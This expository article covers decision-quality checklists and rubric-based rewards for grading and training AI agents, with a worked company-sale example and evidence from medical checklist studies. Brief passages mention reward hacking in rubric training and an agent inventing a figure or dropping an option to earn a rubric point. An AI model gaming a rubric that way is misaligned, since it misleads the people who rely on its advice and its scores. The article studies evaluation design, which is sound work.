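# Decision-quality checklists for AI agents and the decision types they were not written for

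## What a decision-quality checklist checks and what makes decisions differ in type

A decision-quality checklist is a list of yes-or-no criteria for grading how well someone made a decision, given what they could have known at the time. Consultants and business schools teach such lists to managers, and researchers have begun to apply similar ones to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through tasks in many steps. Maloo (2026) points out in *KWBench* that models already draft acquisition memos, mark up contracts and triage clinical decisions. People who rely on this work want to know whether the choices in it are sound before the consequences arrive.

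A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a grader, either a person or another model, uses to compute a score. A checklist is the simplest form of rubric. Developers use the score to compare finished agents and as a reward in training, where the model being trained (the policy) shifts towards whatever scores well. Training therefore passes faults in the checklist on to the policy. Faults are likely when the agent faces a different kind of decision from the one the checklist was written for.

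### Judging the decision apart from its result

Someone who drives home drunk and arrives without an accident has still made a bad decision. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2024) use this example in *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* to distinguish the quality of a decision from its outcome. A careful choice can also end badly because of events nobody controlled. An ex ante assessment therefore uses only what the decision maker could have known beforehand.

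People tend to rate the same decision lower when it happens to turn out badly. This is called outcome bias, and *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists experiments that found it in judgments of medical decisions, gambles and business choices.

AI agents that learn from their own results can show a similar weakness. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, built 256 artificial tasks, each with two interchangeable tools and a log of their past success rates, which were 80 to 93 percent for the better tool and 50 to 70 percent for the worse one. In a scripted earlier run, an agent picked the better tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model, given the log and the lesson, chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh session picked the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when an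 irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Some of this may be reasonable, because the effect was about four times as large where the log did not state that failures were independent, and there a recent failure could be a sign of a real fault. Adding a three-sentence ex ante instruction, to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the outcome, reduced the rate from 11.6 to 7.5 percent.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) gives a practical objection to scoring the choice itself against a key of correct answers, drawn from a study of insurance claims. No key existed, and building one meant asking experts what they would choose, which is costly and gives a different key depending on which experts are asked. A key of recorded outcomes may be easier to get, but it brings luck back into the score and can reflect information the decision maker never had.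 Helzner accepts outcomes as a measure only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Some repeated decisions come close to meeting these assumptions, unlike the sale of a company.

Long agent runs are also hard to assess because a run can fail at any of a hundred points and the final result does not show which choices were at fault. To address this, *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits scientific work into separate choices and uses explicit rules to generate the right answer to each, in 2,000 cases. This gives a clean answer key, but scoring against it measures agreement with the rules. When an independent model answered 60 cases from an earlier version blind, it matched the programmed answer in 15. That figure alone does not show whether the model answered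 poorly or the key is debatable.

A checklist needs no key of either kind. It does need a standard of good decision making that someone has stated in advance.

### The six elements

The most widely taught standard comes from decision analysis, the applied branch of decision theory. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2016), in *Decision Quality*, divide every decision into six elements:

- The frame settles which problem the decision maker is solving: its purpose, its scope and what to take as given.
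- Alternatives are the courses of action open to the decision maker.
- Information is what the decision maker knows or believes but cannot control, including how likely various outcomes are.
- Values are what the decision maker wants, and how much of one good thing they would give up for another.
- Reasoning combines alternatives, information and values into a choice that the decision maker can explain.
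- Commitment is readiness to act on the choice, with the means to do so.

Keelin, Schoemaker and Spetzler (2019) say in *Decision Quality*, a teaching booklet with the same title as the book, that their method fits any decision, simple or complex. The 2024 article limits the claim to "any significant or major decision". The *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, a textbook, defines a good decision by the same six elements, and the McCombs School of Business teaches them on its *Decision Quality* page. This shows that the elements are widely adopted, but it doesn't test the claim, and Spetzler is an author of three of these works. The claim is also hard to refute, since it is difficult to imagine a decision with no problem, no options and nothing at stake. Because it covers every decision, it doesn't specify what a good frame or useful information would look like in a particular case.

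The same tradition treats the elements as links in a chain, so a decision is no better than its weakest link. Keelin and colleagues rate each link from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent means that further improvement would not be worth the effort or delay. If $q_1,\dots,q_6$ are the six ratings, the quality of the decision is at most $\min(q_1,\dots,q_6)$, so excellent analysis cannot make up for a badly framed problem.

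### From an element to a criterion

An element of decision quality, such as alternatives, is too broad for a grader to tick off. In the booklet by Keelin and colleagues, the top rating for alternatives reads, in part, "I've done everything I can reasonably do to develop good alternatives". A person can judge that about their own work, but a grader who has only the memo cannot, and would need something closer to "Does the memo compare at least three options?"

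That version is easy to check but omits part of the original criteria. Keelin and colleagues want alternatives that differ significantly, are potentially attractive and lie within the decision maker's control, but one real option and two decoys would satisfy a requirement for three alternatives. The check for commitment omits even more. Naming a person responsible and a date is some evidence of readiness to act, but an agent can write both without affecting whether anyone will follow through.

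Maloo gives the most explicit rules for this step. Each criterion should test one thing, and it should require a mechanism rather than just an observation, or an action rather than just an acknowledgment. In a task about announcing layoffs, the first draft of one criterion checked whether the response identified the remaining employees as the audience, which a response could satisfy by restating the task. The revised criterion also required the reason, which is that these employees may leave next and the company's future depends on them. Maloo favors yes-or-no items because earlier work at OpenAI found that language models judge narrow claims about a text more accurately than its overall quality.

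Some researchers prefer graded items. *ForeSci* (2026), an evaluation of agents' judgment about where AI research is heading, scores several features of an answer from 0 to 2. Some of these items match the six elements fairly well, such as whether the answer compares alternatives on common criteria and whether it names a concrete condition that would change the decision.

### From criteria to a reward

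*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives the standard construction. Each prompt $x$ comes with $k$ criteria. For a response $y$, the grader returns $c_j(x,y)=1$ if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$. With positive weights, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to undesirable properties by giving a response credit for avoiding them. Ten equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only eleven scores, so ties are common. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) identifies this as a general drawback of yes-or-no scoring.

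A weighted sum can give a different score from the weakest-link rule. Suppose a checklist has six equally weighted criteria, one per element, and a memo fails on the frame but passes the other five. The weighted sum gives it 5/6, while the weakest-link rule gives it zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, meaning that a response that misses a critical criterion can win back the points on easier ones. That paper mainly concerns medical answers, as does much of the research on rubric rewards, but the arithmetic is the same for decisions. If decision quality does follow the weakest-link rule, compensation is less appropriate for decisions than for tasks where partial success has some value of its own.

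*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) tabulates 19 training methods, eight of which use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response receives an advantage. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) defines this advantage as the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so the effect of a response's reward depends on how it compares with the rest of the group.

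### What makes two decisions different in type

A decision type is a class of decisions that share the features that determine what a decision-maker must consider to decide well. Subject matter is a poor guide to these features. Maloo sorted tasks by strategic structure rather than field, because an adviser with a stake in the advice poses the same problem in sales as in clinical pharmacy. Six features account for most of the differences between types.

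Decisions differ in whether they repeat and how easily they can be undone. An insurer that settles thousands of similar claims can learn from its record and adopt a policy, while an owner selling their only company has no previous sales to learn from and must rely on other people's experience. If a choice is easy to undo, trying it may be the best way to learn, and long analysis is a waste. If it is hard to undo, the decision maker has to ask what waiting or taking a smaller first step would be worth.

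Decisions also differ in whether anyone can put usable probabilities on what may happen. This is sometimes possible even in a novel situation. In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips describes a group at the European Medicines Agency that had to choose in 2009 between approving a pandemic influenza vaccine in September, on incomplete trial data, and waiting until October. The group estimated probabilities from past pandemics, then looked for the values that would reverse the answer. Waiting was better only if the chance of a moderate disease, given the delay, exceeded 0.84, and nobody at the first meeting believed it was that high. When even a rough estimate isn't possible, a criterion that requires probabilities encourages the decision-maker to make them up.

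Some decisions involve a strategic counterparty, such as a buyer, a rival or a job candidate, whose moves depend on what they expect the decision maker to do. Information from a counterparty means something different from information about the weather, because the counterparty chooses what to disclose. So their offers and silences are evidence about what they know and want.

Alternatives may come ready-made, as in a choice between three sealed bids, or someone may have to invent them. Spetzler and colleagues describe an oil company whose engineers kept proposing a remote site with its own refinery, which the board kept rejecting. The most valuable option turned out to be extracting the oil there and paying others to refine it, which the engineers had not been proposing. The last feature is ownership. The analyst has one set of values to clarify when there is one owner, but several owners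 will dispute the weights. Phillips recounts how a British committee on radioactive waste collected separate weights from different groups and found that deep disposal came out ahead under all of them.

Phillips, a practising analyst who has worked with organisations for more than 50 years, classifies problems differently, into six types: comparing options, dividing up resources, negotiating, choosing a course of action, handling risk, and updating an opinion as evidence comes in. All six draw on a shared set of ten elements, including objectives, options, trade-offs, probabilities and attitude to risk, but each type uses its own combination. For example, a model for a wage negotiation set out 28 issues and how much each side valued each possible settlement, while a model for replacing a dangerous product was a tree of choices and chance events. This supports the idea that a list made for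 one type will be incomplete for another, but the evidence is one experienced consultant's testimony, not a measurement.

Phillips classifies decisions by the model that the analyst has to build, whereas the six features describe the situation and can be combined freely. For example, an offer to buy a company is both a choice and a negotiation, so it would not fit neatly into either of Phillips's categories. It is easy to describe by features, because it is a one-off decision that is hard to reverse, involves a strategic counterparty, and has alternatives still to invent.

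Two other uses of the term "decision type" can cause confusion. Keelin and colleagues sort decisions into life-shaping, significant and in-the-moment ones, which helps a person judge how much effort to spend but gives little guidance on what to examine. Zeng and colleagues use "decision types" to mean 24 recurring questions in research, such as whether the evidence is sufficient or which tool to use next.

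### An invented example: ten criteria and two memos

Suppose a company has a checklist of ten equally weighted criteria for capital investments such as new plants and machines. An AI agent now has to advise the owner of a private company who has just received an offer to buy it. The owner has 48 hours to accept, and accepting starts 60 days of exclusivity, during which the owner may not negotiate with anyone else. The checklist and the two memos below are invented, but the terms of the offer come from Maloo, who observed that models tend to value such an offer by its cash flows without accounting for the buyer's reasons for setting those terms.

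Memo A estimates the company's value from its expected cash flows, compares the price with that estimate and takes the terms as given. Memo B treats the deadline as evidence about the buyer, recommends asking for an extension and proposes checking other buyers' interest before signing.

| | Criterion | Element | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the decision and its owner | Frame | yes | yes |
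| 2 | Compares three options | Alternatives | yes | yes |
| 3 | Gives sources for cash flows | Information | yes | no |
| 4 | Gives ranges for uncertainties | Information | yes | yes |
| 5 | Names the discount rate (the yearly rate for marking down later money) | Values | yes | no |
| 6 | States the trade-off between risk and return | Values | no | yes |
| 7 | Gives the net present value (future cash flows in today's money) of each option | Reasoning | yes | no |
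| 8 | Includes a sensitivity analysis (how the result moves when assumptions change) | Reasoning | yes | no |
| 9 | Names the person responsible | Commitment | yes | yes |
| 10 | Gives a timetable | Commitment | yes | yes |
| | Score | | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Memo B is still the better advice. According to Maloo, a rational buyer imposes such terms only when they believe the company is worth more than the price. The deadline keeps the owner from finding out what others would pay, and exclusivity then removes the owner's bargaining power. That reading is a little too confident, because a buyer can have ordinary reasons to hurry, such as financing that expires. But the owner can see on the day the offer arrives that the price may be too low, and can investigate with little effort, so memo B deserves credit for raising the possibility even if no higher bid ever comes. A real weakness of the memo is that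 it includes no valuation, so the owner does not know below what price to walk away.

The six elements can accommodate all this. Memo A's mistake is in the frame, because it treats a negotiation as a valuation. But the checklist tests the frame only with criterion 1, which is adequate for buying a machine and which both memos meet. So the elements may fit every decision even though the criteria derived from them do not. Applying the weakest-link rule to these ten items would not help either, since each memo fails at least one and would score zero.

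The list has three separate problems. The first is a coverage gap, meaning a requirement that matters for the decision is missing from the list. No item covers the buyer's motives, whether the deadline can be moved, or other bidders.

A misfit criterion is on the list and works for familiar decisions, but in this one it rewards the wrong thing or nothing useful. Criterion 7 is an example. "Ask for an extension" has no cash flows of its own, and its worth depends on how the buyer reacts, so an agent trying to earn the point will either invent a figure or drop the option. The problem with criterion 10 is subtler. Memo A earns the point with a plan to sign within 48 hours, so the buyer's pressure is treated as evidence of the owner's commitment. Experts also make this kind of error. Phillips helped a healthcare company compare substances that sharpen medical scans, and asked its experts to set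 weights for a typical patient. That idea came from earlier work for drug regulators, who decide about populations. Radiologists decide about individual patients, so the experts objected that the model would not apply to many of them. They then wrote eight patient descriptions, each with its own weights.

The remaining failure is that the checklist weights its criteria wrongly. The source of the cash-flow figures still matters, because the owner needs a floor price. But criteria 3, 5, 7 and 8 give stand-alone valuation 40% of the score, while the trade-off between the certainty of accepting the offer and the risk of losing it gets 10%.

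The distinction matters because the repairs differ and cannot replace one another. Memo B outscores memo A under the existing ten criteria only if $w_6 > w_3+w_5+w_7+w_8$. Raising the weight of criterion 6 from 1 to 5 puts B ahead, 0.71 to 0.64. But if memo A then gains one sentence on risk and return, it scores 1.0 and still contains nothing about the buyer. With every weight at 1, deleting criterion 7 leaves A ahead, 0.89 to 0.67. Adding three criteria to the original list, one each for the meaning of the terms, the attempt to extend the deadline and the search for other buyers, produces a tie at 9 out of 13. Adding these three criteria and deleting criterion 7 puts B ahead, 0.75 to 0.67.

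## Choosing between detailed items and general criteria

Adding three criteria to the company-sale checklist and deleting one put the better memo ahead, but whoever made those changes already knew that the buyer's motives mattered. A general criterion such as "the memo frames the decision correctly" would have covered those motives without any changes. However, the grader would have had to work out what the correct frame was, and a grader who saw the offer as a valuation problem would have passed both memos.

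Choosing a detailed list over a general one means relying on the author's foresight rather than the judgment of whoever applies the list. Most of the evidence about which to trust comes from medicine and education.

### When the right answer is missing from the list

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues asked 90 medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. The students chose from 30 tests on a computer, read the results and gave a diagnosis. A control group did only this. Another group also received a general instruction to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them. The remaining students received the same instruction plus a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list came in two versions, each containing the right diagnosis for three of the patients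 and omitting it for the other three.

| | Share of diagnoses correct | Mean time per case | Mean confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 0.49 | 2:59 | 59 |
| General instruction only | 0.53 | 3:28 | 65 |
| List without the right diagnosis | 0.43 | 4:20 | 68 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 0.75 | 3:52 | 73 |

Only the list with the right diagnosis improved accuracy significantly. The difference between 0.43 and 0.49 is not significant (P = 0.602), so the experiment neither shows that an incomplete list does harm nor rules it out. After adjustment for case difficulty, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 9, and the researchers chose the sample size to detect large effects.

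The effect on confidence is clearer. After adjustment, students were about 10 points more confident with either list than with none. Those whose list lacked the right diagnosis were therefore more confident without being right more often, even though the researchers had told them it might be missing.

These figures still favor detailed lists. If the list contains the right diagnosis in a share $q$ of cases, expected accuracy is $0.75q + 0.43(1-q)$. That exceeds the 0.53 from the general instruction once $q$ is above 0.31, so a list that omits the answer in most cases could still do better than general advice. The threshold for doing better than no list is 0.19, although it rises to 0.58 at the unfavorable ends of the 95 percent intervals. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, but the diagnoses missing from a list are likely to be uncommon ones, and some of those may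 be the most dangerous to miss.

The complete list seems to have helped by often supplying a diagnosis that the student would not have thought of. Students included the right diagnosis among the possibilities they wrote down in 89 percent of cases with the complete list, 66 percent with the incomplete list and 69 percent with the general instruction. The general instruction supplied no diagnoses, and students who received it wrote down only about four per case, roughly as many as people in earlier studies considered with no prompting.

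The experiment tested a list of possible answers given to the person deciding, whereas a grader's checklist contains requirements for a good decision. The closest parallel is an agent that sees its checklist before it starts work. The cases were typical examples of common conditions, and the participants were fourth-year students. An experienced doctor might gain less from the list and also be better at noticing what is missing from it.

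### What the grader has to supply

"General" can mean that a criterion applies to many kinds of decision or that it leaves a lot to the grader. The two often go together, as three wordings of one requirement from the company sale illustrate:

| Criterion | Where it applies | What the grader must work out |
|---|---|---|
| "The frame is right" | Any decision | What a right frame would be, and whether the memo has it |
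| "Explains what the other party's terms suggest about its aims" | Decisions with a strategic counterparty | Whether the explanation is plausible |
| "Explains why the buyer wants an answer within 48 hours" | This offer and close copies of it | Little more than whether the explanation is there |

Some criteria are both widely applicable and easy to check. For example, "Names a finding that would reverse the recommendation" suits most decisions, and a grader doesn't need to be an expert to look for it. Such criteria are worth finding first because they avoid much of the trade-off. But they are limited in what they can test, because an agent can name such a finding and still have misunderstood the buyer.

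Dividing a rubric into smaller items does not necessarily make the items specific. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which are checklists. Even a checklist item can be vague. For example, "Is the frame right?" has a yes-or-no answer, but two graders may well disagree about it.

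Decades ago, some school tests had rubrics that were too specific, and others had rubrics that were too general. Popham (1997), in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics*, describes a test that showed students a cross-section of a vacuum bottle and asked which materials people had to invent before such bottles could come into wide use. Every criterion in its rubric concerned that picture. Popham suspects that publishers like such criteria because scorers work faster and agree more often, but teachers can't learn from them which skill to teach. Other rubrics described the best work as "a superior response to the task", which is just as unhelpful to teachers.

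Popham recommends three to five criteria, each a teachable part of the skill that applies across many similar tasks, and would accept less agreement among scorers for the sake of better teaching. This is an experienced tester's opinion, without data. It is based partly on the concern that busy teachers won't use a long rubric, which doesn't apply to a model grader. The concern about teaching also applies to training. Rewarding an agent for explaining this buyer's deadline may teach it to write about deadlines, while rewarding it for explaining the other party's terms is more likely to help it in a wage negotiation too. A developer would have to test that conjecture.

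### Whether checklists miss expertise

Medical schools have directly compared grading by checklist with grading by broader ratings. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates go from station to station, often meeting an actor who plays a patient, and examiners score them with a checklist of actions, broader ratings, or both. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) reported that at two psychiatry stations, ratings rose with the candidates' expertise but checklist scores did not. Critics of checklists cite this result more than any other.

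A plausible explanation is that experts take shortcuts. A doctor who already suspects one condition asks only the few questions that would confirm it or rule it out, and loses points for skipping the routine questions that a cautious student asks every patient. An agent could lose points in the same way if it sees at once that an offer depends on the buyer's deadline and spends little of its memo on standard analysis.

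However, two stations are a small basis for a general rule. Wood and Pugh re-examined the claim in 2019 with internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years, using checklists and rating scales at 27 stations. Both scores rose equally with training at 13 stations, and the ratings rose while the checklist scores did not at only one. They concluded that the purpose of the examination should determine the choice, since neither method is generally better at detecting expertise.

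How items are scored may also matter. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (2013) found that a checklist for heart ultrasound distinguished levels of expertise among 45 physicians. The paper suggests that the checklist succeeded where yes-or-no checklists had failed partly because its items used a five-point scale. The study did not test a yes-or-no version for comparison, so this remains a guess.

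The choice also depends on who does the grading. Regehr and colleagues found that experts' global ratings were more consistent from station to station than checklist scores and agreed better with other evidence of skill. Giving the experts the checklist as well did not improve their ratings. If that holds for decisions, a detailed list adds little when the grader already knows what to look for, and is mainly useful for graders who know less than the list's author. A language model could be either kind of grader, depending on the decision. For example, it may know the usual pitfalls of buying a machine but overlook what an exclusivity clause means.

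### Criteria that appear only when the grader sees the work

The medical studies compare methods by how well their scores track training or other measures of skill. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, raises a more basic objection that would apply even if graders never made mistakes. The objection concerns university work with no single correct answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations.

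Sadler contrasts analytic and holistic grading. An analytic grader judges the work on each preset criterion and combines the results, usually by a formula. A holistic grader forms an overall impression while noticing whatever stands out, decides on a grade, and then names the criteria that explain it. Sadler argues that the two methods would give many works different grades, because preset criteria often fail to capture a work's special characteristics. On this account, some criteria come to mind only once the grader sees the work, so thinking harder beforehand would not have put them on the list.

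Graders can often recognize a good idea that they would not have thought of themselves. For example, a grader with no experience of company sales might never think to write a criterion about deadlines, but could recognize on reading memo B that its point about the deadline is important and that memo A lacks it.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, to claim that one method comes closer to the truth, Sadler has to assume that each work has a true grade, and concedes that this begs the question of what a true grade could be. Second, holistic judgment has its own faults. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (2025), another study of clinical examinations, describes global ratings as open to subjectivity and bias, though it also notes that checklists often fail to show why a performance was poor. Outcome bias, for instance, can easily affect an overall impression,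 but the result of a sale is less likely to change the answer to "Does the memo compare three options?"

Sadler also excludes work whose quality is fully defined by the criteria. One example is a method for solving a class of technical problems, which graders can judge by whether it works, how efficiently it runs and how well it handles difficult cases. If nothing else matters, a preset list of criteria is complete. Some repeated decisions are close to this kind of work, such as whether to pay a routine insurance claim under a clear policy. A one-off decision for which some options have yet to be devised is much more like an essay.

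### When a detailed checklist pays for itself

Lawyers face the same choice when they write laws. A speed limit is a rule, because its content is fixed before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what speed was reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to create, while standards usually take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later judges what they did.

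The costs of a checklist follow the same pattern. Suppose that a checklist for one decision type takes 40 hours of expert time to write, and that grading with it takes half an hour less per decision than grading with general criteria. If $F$ is the writing time and $s$ the time saved per decision, the checklist pays for itself after

$$n=\frac{F}{s}=\frac{40}{0.5}=80$$

decisions. An insurer may grade that many in a day, while the owner of a single company will never get there.

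This leaves out mistakes. Lawyers call a rule underinclusive when it fails to cover conduct that it should cover, and overinclusive when it covers conduct that it should not. A coverage gap resembles the first problem and a misfit criterion the second. Let $p$ be the share of decisions that the checklist's author did not foresee, and $L$ the average extra loss from using the checklist on one of them instead of general criteria, expressed in hours of expert time. There is also a benefit to count. On the decisions that the author did foresee, the checklist may prevent mistakes that general criteria would have let through, as the complete list did for the students in Berlin. If this is worth $g$ hours per foreseen decision, the break-even point becomes

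$$n=\frac{F}{s+(1-p)\,g-p\,L}$$

and the checklist never pays if the denominator is zero or negative. With $L$ at 4 hours, the results are:

| Share of decisions not foreseen | Break-even if $g=0$ | Break-even if $g=0.25$ hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 54 |
| 5% | 134 | 75 |
| 10% | 400 | 124 |
| 15% | never | 356 |
| 20% | never | never |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. When unforeseen decisions are rare, they raise the break-even point only modestly above the original 80. As they become more common, the break-even point rises steeply. Beyond some share, the checklist loses more than it saves on the average decision, so no number of decisions can make up for the effort of writing it.

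Half an hour is a realistic saving for a human grader, but a model grader reads a memo in seconds under either kind of criterion, so $s$ is close to zero. Models can also draft the checklist, which reduces $F$. The choice then depends on accuracy, and the detailed checklist is better if $(1-p)g$ exceeds $pL$. With $g$ at 0.25 and $L$ at 4, the author must have foreseen about 94 percent of the decisions. The diagnosis experiment gave a much lower threshold because its gain from a complete list was larger than its loss from an incomplete one. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much harm the unforeseen mistakes do, and for a decision such as selling a company they could do a lot.

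Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as a law requires when they can easily find out what it requires. An AI agent in training learns what a criterion requires only through its scores, and if graders interpret a vague criterion differently from one response to the next, it learns less from those scores. This is a reason to use detailed items in training, even where a capable grader could manage without them.

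Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A court applying a broad standard can still examine a case closely. Similarly, a grader with a general criterion can write down what the criterion requires for the decision at hand, then check the memo against those requirements. This provides the detail of a checklist without anyone having to foresee the decision.

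### General principles and specific rules for AI models

AI developers faced this choice early on when writing principles to guide a model's behavior. In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges responses against written principles, and its judgments supply part of the training signal. Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, compared principles aimed at particular problems, such as a stated desire for power, with a single principle that amounted to doing what is best for humanity. The largest models they trained generalized well from the single principle and became mostly harmless assistants. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

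Those models are several generations old, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. It does suggest that a general principle works only as well as the model understands its implications, since only the largest models could work out what the principle left unstated.

Anthropic's later guidance relies more on that understanding. The constitution the company published for its Claude models in January 2026 generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder to manipulate, but says they often fail to anticipate a situation and can lead to poor results when a model follows them rigidly. One of its examples is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Anthropic worries that a model trained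 on such a rule could come to see itself as more concerned with protecting itself than with helping.

The constitution nevertheless keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. It reserves firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would be severe enough to make predictability critical, where individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. This is a developer's reasoned policy for behavior, not a test of any grading method, but the reasons also apply to grading, and they don't all favor general criteria for high-stakes decisions. A specific item is safer when a checklist's author can name the serious mistake in advance, such as signing an exclusivity agreement without legal advice, but it can't help with a mistake that nobody has thought of.

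### A direct comparison on AI agents

*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) compares fixed and task-specific criteria on runs by AI agents. The fixed rubric uses helpfulness, fluency and safety for every task. For the task-specific rubric, a model reads the description of a type of task and writes a rubric for it, normally with five dimensions. If the task is to chain calls to several software services, the dimensions might include choosing the right service and recovering from errors. A grader model then scores each step of the run from 1 to 5 on each dimension.

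Ding reports how strongly the scores correlate with human experts' rankings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The headline figures are about 0.46 for fixed dimensions and 0.77 for task-specific ones. The 0.77 is an average over three collections of tasks, while the 0.46 appears only in an introductory illustration. A more detailed set of results, for tasks on websites, shows where the gain comes from:

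| Method of grading | Correlation with human rankings |
|---|---|
| Fixed generic rubric | 0.51 |
| Fixed rubric written for the domain | 0.65 |
| Fixed generic rubric, with as many grading calls as the full method | 0.68 |
| Task-specific rubric, without weighting steps by relevance | 0.72 |
| Full method | 0.79 |

A fixed rubric for the domain achieves half of the improvement from 0.51 to 0.79. The generic rubric does slightly better than that when the grader reasons through every step and makes as many calls as the full method. So part of the improvement comes from more careful grading rather than from the criteria. The full method also discards runs that fall below a minimum on any dimension, which leaves 61.5 percent of the pairs. If the correlation covers only those pairs, some of the final improvement may come from dropping cases that are hard to rank.

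The fixed rubric also represents general criteria poorly. Its criteria of helpfulness, fluency and safety come from evaluating chat assistants, and fluency has little to do with whether an agent called the right service. Five experts rated the completeness of the rubrics for 60 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. The fixed rubric scored 1.6, against 3.7 for manual domain templates, 4.1 for model-written rubrics and 4.5 for expert-designed ones. The comparison therefore shows that criteria meant for another purpose grade agents badly. General criteria that suit the task, such as the six elements of decision quality for decisions, might have done much better.

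The study also does not compare familiar with unfamiliar decisions. Ding does test a new kind of task, repairing software, and rubric scores there have a correlation of 0.77 with whether the repair passed. But the model wrote a new rubric for that task. To test how well a detailed rubric works in a situation it was not written for, Ding would have had to grade the repairs with the rubric for websites.

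On specialized tasks, however, the model-written rubrics sometimes lacked items that experts included, such as how the agent handles limits on the number of requests it may send. Longer rubrics did not solve this. Five dimensions worked best, and with more than six, the dimensions increasingly overlapped. That is close to the three to five that Popham recommended, although his advice was for schoolteachers and this result comes from a model grading software agents.

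### What should decide the level of detail

The most useful evidence on which details to keep comes from another clinical examination. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) used six cases, each with a checklist of about 20 items that covered a thorough examination. Four clinicians picked the items that help distinguish between the competing diagnoses. The researchers scored 155 final-year students on both the full checklists and the selected items.

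The short checklists did better on most measures. Actors filled them in more accurately, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.84 compared with 0.75. Individual items also separated strong students from weak ones more clearly, at 0.42 compared with 0.28. Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that students can perform thoroughness items without thinking, so these items do little to measure clinical reasoning.

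Similarly, an item belongs on a decision checklist if its answer could change which option a competent adviser recommends. In the company sale, "names the person responsible" fails this test because it is equally easy to satisfy whether the owner signs or waits. "Gives sources for cash flows" passes if the offer is close to the company's estimated value, since a small error could then reverse the advice. An item about other buyers passes easily. Applying this test usually leaves fewer items, so the author can make each one more specific. Items needed for other reasons, such as a legal duty to record who made the decision, belong in a separate check because they don't measure how good the decision was.

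The clinicians could select the discriminating items because they knew which diagnoses were competing. Someone writing a checklist for a new decision type may not know the serious options, and then can't tell which details separate them. Shortening the lists also only slightly improved how well scores generalized, raising the study's coefficient for this from 0.504 to 0.533 on a scale from 0 to 1.

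A single checklist can reasonably mix specific items with general criteria. Specific items work best where the author knows the options and the usual mistakes, because they give the grader knowledge it may lack and provide a clearer training signal. Without that knowledge, the author would be guessing at specific items, so a general criterion with a capable grader is better. For routine insurance claims, almost the whole list can be specific, because the author can learn from past files which facts change the answer. For the sale of a company, the author can be specific about known traps such as exclusivity, but should use general criteria for how the decision is framed and the search for alternatives, and focus on finding a grader who understands negotiations.

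A developer can check how capable the grader is before choosing. If experts and the model grader reach similar verdicts on a general criterion across a sample of memos, there is little need to break it into specific items. If they disagree, the experts' reasons are good material for those items.

The share of decisions that the author failed to foresee is much harder to estimate. Authors tend to think of decisions they already know, which their checklist handles well. Users may also miss the problem if they react like the students in Berlin, who became more confident even when the answer was not on their list. An estimate of $p$ has to come from decisions the author did not use in writing the checklist.

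## Testing a checklist on decision types it was not written for

A developer can estimate how a checklist will perform on unforeseen decisions by treating a known decision type as if it were unforeseen. The developer should do this before using the score as a reward, because training will pass any gap in the checklist on to the agent. Three further tests use the scores of actual memos: the developer edits a good memo, writes a bad one that earns full marks, and compares the checklist's ranking with that of experts.

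### Leaving out one decision type

The developer gathers past decisions of several types and sets aside every decision of one type. Someone writes the checklist from the remaining decisions. Experts who have not seen the checklist then list what a good decision of the omitted type requires, and the developer compares the checklist with their list.

Suppose the omitted type is the sale of a company and the checklist is the ten-item list for capital investments. The experts list 20 requirements, and the checklist contains 11 of them:

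$$\text{coverage}=\frac{11}{20}=0.55\qquad\text{share of misfit criteria}=\frac{3}{10}=0.30$$

The criteria that don't fit this decision are the net present value of each option, the timetable, and the name of the person responsible. That name is informative in a large company, but here only the owner can sell, so naming them adds no information. The other seven criteria contain 11 requirements because some include more than one. Criterion 1, for example, requires stating both the decision and the decision's owner.

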